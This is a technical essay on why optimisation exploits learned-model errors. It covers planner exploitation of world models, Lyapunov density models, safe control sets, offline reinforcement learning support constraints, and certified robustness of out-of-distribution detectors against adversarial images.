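Searching for large errors finds worse inputs than random sampling does, and many deployed systems contain such a search by accident. A robot's planner compares thousands of plans and picks the one its model rates best. An attacker may alter an image repeatedly until the system makes a mistake.

A bound that covers every input in a region R holds no matter how the input is chosen. If a model's predicted cost is within ε of the true cost for every plan in R, the plan in R with the lowest predicted cost has a true cost at most 2ε above the lowest true cost in R. An average error or a coverage figure applies only to the distribution on which developers measured it, and selecting inputs changes the distribution the model receives.

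### Small risks over many steps

A 0.1% risk of leaving the region at each step adds up to about 63% over 1,000 independent steps. Keeping the total below 1% requires a risk per step of about 0.001%. To confirm a risk that small with 95% confidence, developers would need about 300,000 independent test inputs with no rejections, and the result would apply only if the running system received inputs from the same distribution.

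One departure can also make later ones more likely. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) note in *DexDICE* that errors compound over long runs when a controller simply copies an expert's actions. Suppose the controller makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step of a 1,000-step run. If it always recovers immediately, an average of one step is wrong. If the first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states from which it never recovers, an average of about 368 steps are wrong.

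### Model exploitation

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu et al., 2022) uses the term model exploitation for cases in which a model's wrong predictions lead a controller to choose poor or even catastrophic actions. A planner tends to find such predictions because it searches for plans that the model predicts will perform well, and these include both good plans and plans whose performance the model overestimates.

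Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost favors plans whose costs the model underestimates, even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans whose true costs are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, and the model adds an independent error from the same distribution to each. On average, the plan with the lowest predicted cost has a predicted cost of about −4.6 but a true cost of only about −2.3, so half of its apparent advantage over the average plan is model error.

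Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after a sequence of actions. Their main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples new sequences similar to those. It repeats this 30 times. The researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every round.

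Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. Its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

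They then checked whether common scores could separate the failing plans from the successful ones. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, for the door task and for a task in which a robot arm moves a cube.

| Score | Door task | Cube task |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from predicted end state to nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other OOD scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
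| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Distance to the training data was useless here because the planner had already selected plans whose predicted end state looked like the goal, a familiar kind of state. A membership test on a model's predictions can therefore accept a plan whose real outcome is very different from the predicted one. Even with every action limited to the training range, the final plan in the cube task failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

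In the door task, Tian and colleagues traced the failures to faulty training data, in which the recorded positions changed only half as much per action as the images showed. Retraining on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%. Adding a check without retraining the world model raised it to 76%. A small second network estimates the actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions do not match the estimate. The check greatly reduces exploitation but does not bound the error of any plan.

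Another remedy is to collect data from the states the planner reaches. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly retrains the world model on the trajectories produced by the planner's choices, which enlarges the region where the model's predictions are reliable.

### Networks inside a probabilistic model

Tian and colleagues expect the same behaviour wherever a planner optimises against a learned model. They did not test probabilistic inference, but a similar problem can arise there. Suppose a probabilistic model uses a network to compute the likelihood, which is the probability of the observations given values of the unknown quantities. An inference procedure proposes such values and weights each by its prior probability times the network's likelihood.

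If the true likelihood is the same everywhere, but the network overestimates its logarithm by 20 in a region with a prior probability of one in a million, the error multiplies the region's weight by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The region then receives 99.8% of the posterior probability. Random test draws from the prior would land there only once in a million on average, but an inference procedure that works well will find the region and stay there.

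Engineers can build a membership test into the model by giving zero probability to every proposal outside R. If the network's log-likelihood is within ε of the truth throughout R, the resulting probabilities differ from the correct ones for R by a factor of at most e^(2ε), which is 1.22 for ε = 0.1. An average error of 0.1 does not guarantee this bound.

### How a density threshold leads into a dead end

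A controller can keep every step inside a level set, where density is high, and still reach a state from which every action leaves that set. Kang and colleagues construct an example in which the states are whole numbers. The system starts at 0, each action adds a whole number to the state, and the reward equals the action, so moving right earns the planner more reward.

In a version for a planner that looks ten steps ahead, the training data contain single steps to the left from each position between 0 and −9, and single steps to the right from each position between 0 and 9. Each of these moves has probability 1/22. At −10 the only recorded action is to stay still, also with probability 1/22. At 10 the data spread the same probability evenly over 1,000 actions, so each has probability 1/22,000.

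Suppose the planner must keep the probability at 1/22 or more at each of the ten steps it plans. It moves right, because ten steps to the right satisfy the rule. From position 1 on, the data contain only steps to the right, and at 10 no action satisfies the rule. If the planner had moved left, the system could have stayed at −10 forever. The planner fails even though it knows the dynamics and the probabilities exactly. Kang and colleagues prove that such an example exists for every planning horizon.

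### Lyapunov density models

Their solution adapts an idea from control theory. A control Lyapunov function assigns an energy to every state so that some action always keeps the energy from rising, which engineers use to prove that a system can stay near a resting point. A Lyapunov density model assigns a number G(s, a) to each pair of a state s and an action a. If f(s, a) is the next state and P(s, a) is the density of the training data, G is a continuous function that must satisfy two conditions for every pair:

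some next action a′ has G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a)

G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a)

For any density threshold c, the pairs with G(s, a) ≤ −log c form a sublevel set of G. The first condition ensures that from any pair in the set, some next action leads to another pair in the set. The second ensures that every pair in the set has a density of at least c. A controller that starts in the set can therefore stay at or above that density forever. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics.

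The least restrictive choice of G is the lowest density that the system will have to pass through if it acts as well as possible from then on, written as a negative logarithm:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over future actions of (max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t))

In the whole-number example, the first step left has a value of ln 22, about 3.1, and the first step right has a value of ln 22,000, about 10. A threshold of 3.1 allows only the step left.

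To compute G, Kang and colleagues start with G(s, a) = −log P(s, a) and repeatedly apply a backup rule:

G(s, a) ← max(−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′))

Each repetition takes one more future step into account. In the example, the value of the first step right stays at 3.1 for nine repetitions and rises to 10 at the tenth. The values converge to the least restrictive G wherever it is finite.

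The size of the resulting set depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outwards unless the controller acts. Only a small part of the high-density region remained when the data came from random actions, but most of it remained when they came from a noisy controller that stabilised the system.

For realistic tasks, neural networks have to learn both the density and G from recorded transitions, and their errors weaken the guarantee. The main error analysis also multiplies future values by a discount γ below 1, which loosens the density bound over time. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.001, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, even without learning error.

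The researchers tested the method on a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient whose glucose level the controller had to regulate. In all three tests, the method achieved a higher median reward than planning did with a density threshold, with a penalty-like limit on disagreement between several models, or with no constraint. Each constrained method used its own best threshold. With a loose threshold the hopping robot fell over, with a moderate one it reached its goal, and with a strict one it stood still.

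Kang and colleagues state that being in-distribution "does not necessarily guarantee" that a model is accurate. Their theorem shows how to keep a controller near its data, but bounding the model's error there requires a separate argument. Knuth and colleagues first bound the model's error within a trusted domain, and their planner then uses that bound to keep the robot inside the domain.

### Regions that a controller can hold

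A set of states is control-invariant if, from any state in it, some choice of actions can keep the system in the set forever. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that outside the largest control-invariant set of safe states, no fixed rule for choosing actions can keep the system safe for all time with probability 1. A region used to guarantee a controller's safety must therefore exclude every state from which no choice of actions can keep the system safe, even if this reduces the region's coverage.

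How closely engineers can compute the largest invariant set depends on the system. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, recommend numerical methods for systems with few state variables and known equations, and learned methods for systems with many variables. Learned sets are approximate. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) reports that almost 1% of 100,000 states sampled near the edges of learned safe sets violated the invariance condition. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust a learned safety filter according to its recent prediction errors and describe the resulting guarantee as soft rather than hard.

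### Support constraints in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller on recorded data alone, without letting it try out actions. Many methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with the update

Q(s, a) ← reward + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. The maximum favours actions whose value the network overestimates, which are often actions missing from the data. The controller never tries these actions during training, so nothing corrects the mistake, and the update passes it back to earlier states.

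Two methods from 2019 restrict the choice of actions. BCQ, by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, trains a generative model of the recorded actions and chooses only among actions close to the model's samples. BEAR, by Kumar and colleagues, keeps the controller within the support of the recorded actions but lets it choose an action more or less often than it appears in the data. If 1% of recorded drivers took a shortcut, the controller could take it every time, whereas a controller that had to match the data would take it 1% of the time. Kang and colleagues cite both methods as constraints that account only for the next step.

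DexDICE, a method from November 2026, applies a support constraint to the whole run. It learns from one set of demonstrations that are safe but may be slow, and another that perform well but may be unsafe. If d is the distribution of state-action pairs that a controller visits, and d_safe and d_fast are those of the two sets of demonstrations, the method solves

minimise KL(d‖d_fast) subject to supp(d) ⊆ supp(d_safe)

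KL measures how much d differs from d_fast. Further constraints ensure that d follows from the system's dynamics, so the method accounts for where each action leads. To estimate the support, Seo and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the safe demonstrations from a larger unlabelled collection. They set its threshold so that it rejects less than a chosen share of the safe demonstrations, 1% in the main benchmark.

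The paper proves that, under several conditions, a controller confined to the estimated support never visits the unsafe region, with probability at least 1 − δ. One condition is that the classifier's error is small at every state-action pair, which no finite test can confirm. The theorem defines the unsafe region as everything in the unlabelled data outside the support of the safe demonstrations. It therefore guarantees agreement with the demonstrations, and implies physical safety only if everything in their support is safe, which the paper explicitly assumes.

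The theorem applies to an ideal controller. The controller that Seo and colleagues train samples its actions from a Gaussian, which gives every possible action a positive density, including those outside the support. Replacing each proposed action with one inside the estimated support reduces this mismatch with the ideal controller, but some states may have no such action.

The method still worked well in practice. It met the cost limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks and had the highest reward of all safe methods on 19. On a real wheeled robot, it reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, but with ten trials the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

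### Small deliberate changes

An adversary can often cause a large error very close to a training example. Suppose a model's error is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If the adversary changes every pixel value by 0.01 and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the error changes by about 3.1. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel and the error typically changes by about 0.06. Both changes move the image the same distance, about 0.55.

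A valid Lipschitz constant already covers the attack. In this example it is about 5.5, so a shift of 0.55 in the input can change the error by at most about 3.1. But across 100,000 pairs of points that differ in random directions, the largest slope is only about 0.45. An estimate from random pairs can therefore be more than ten times too low, even though the error is smooth and has no hidden steep region.

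An attacker can also target the membership test. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) searched for small changes to images of pure noise that would make detectors accept them. The Mahalanobis score separated unaltered noise from CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly. After the search, its AUROC was 0, meaning that every altered noise image scored as more typical than every photograph. The AUROC of a detector trained to have low confidence on a large collection of outliers fell from 0.988 to 0.

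A test based on balls around training points does not have this weakness, because any input that passes is within the stated distance of a training point, whoever produced it. An attacker can still look for the worst error inside the balls, so the guarantee again depends on a valid Lipschitz constant.

### Detectors with proved behaviour

Meinke and Hein also built a classifier whose confidence provably falls far from the data. It combines an ordinary network with two density estimates, p_in for the training data and p_out for a broad collection of other images. With M classes and equal weight on both densities, the probability of class y is

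p(y | x) = (p_in(x) · p_net(y | x) + p_out(x) / M) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

Both densities are sums of Gaussians, and those in p_out are wider. Far from all the data, p_out is therefore much larger than p_in, and every class gets a probability close to 1/M. The researchers derive an explicit distance beyond which the probabilities are within any chosen tolerance of 1/M. They also bound the confidence throughout a ball around a given point.

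For two Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the wider one becomes denser at a distance of about 1.9 from the centre in two dimensions, but only at about 75 in 3,072 dimensions. The proof is therefore most useful for inputs very unlike the data, such as noise. The method's error rate on CIFAR-10 was only slightly higher than an ordinary network's, at 5.8% compared with 5.6%. But it gives no useful guarantee for photographs of unfamiliar objects, because the density estimates are too simple.

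*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses interval bound propagation to obtain guarantees closer to the data. The method starts with a range for each pixel, such as its value plus or minus 0.01, and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer. The last layer gives an upper limit on the network's confidence for all versions of the image within those pixel ranges. Training lowers this limit for a large collection of outliers.

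If training applies the strict limit to every outlier, the network also loses confidence on a significant part of the ordinary data, because some outliers look like the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore apply the limit only to the easier outliers, for instance the easiest 80%.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) keeps the standard classifier and adds a small separate network that estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution. Only the small network needs a proven upper bound on its output. If its estimate stays below 0.2 for all altered versions of an outlier, a ten-class classifier's confidence on them stays below 0.28.

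The table shows results with CIFAR-10 photographs as ordinary inputs and images of house numbers as outliers. The guaranteed AUROC is a proven lower bound on the AUROC when an attacker can change each pixel value of an outlier by up to 0.01.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC without attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0 |
| Strict limit on all outliers | 87.0% | 0.626 | 0.349 |
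| Strict limit on the easiest 80% | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.434 |
| Separate small network | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.533 |

The separate network preserves accuracy, but its guarantee is still weak. Meinke and colleagues report that when a detector accepts 95% of ordinary images, no method, including their own, gives a useful limit on the share of altered outliers it accepts. Proving one would require a stricter threshold, which rejects more ordinary images.

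Later methods use randomised smoothing, which averages a detector's output over many noisy copies of the input. The average changes only slowly as the input changes, so a small alteration has a provably limited effect. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) applies the technique to any classifier without special training. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports a guaranteed AUROC of 0.982 on images of metal grids for alterations of length up to 0.2. More noise can extend the guarantee to larger alterations, but too much hides the defects the detector has to find.

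*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses a network built so that its score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance between inputs. If the test accepts positive scores and an outlier scores −0.5, changing the outlier by a distance of less than 0.5 cannot get it accepted. For an outlier that scores −0.1, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.1. Engineers could raise the threshold to 0.4 to give it the same margin as the first outlier, but the test would then reject every ordinary input that scores between 0 and 0.4.
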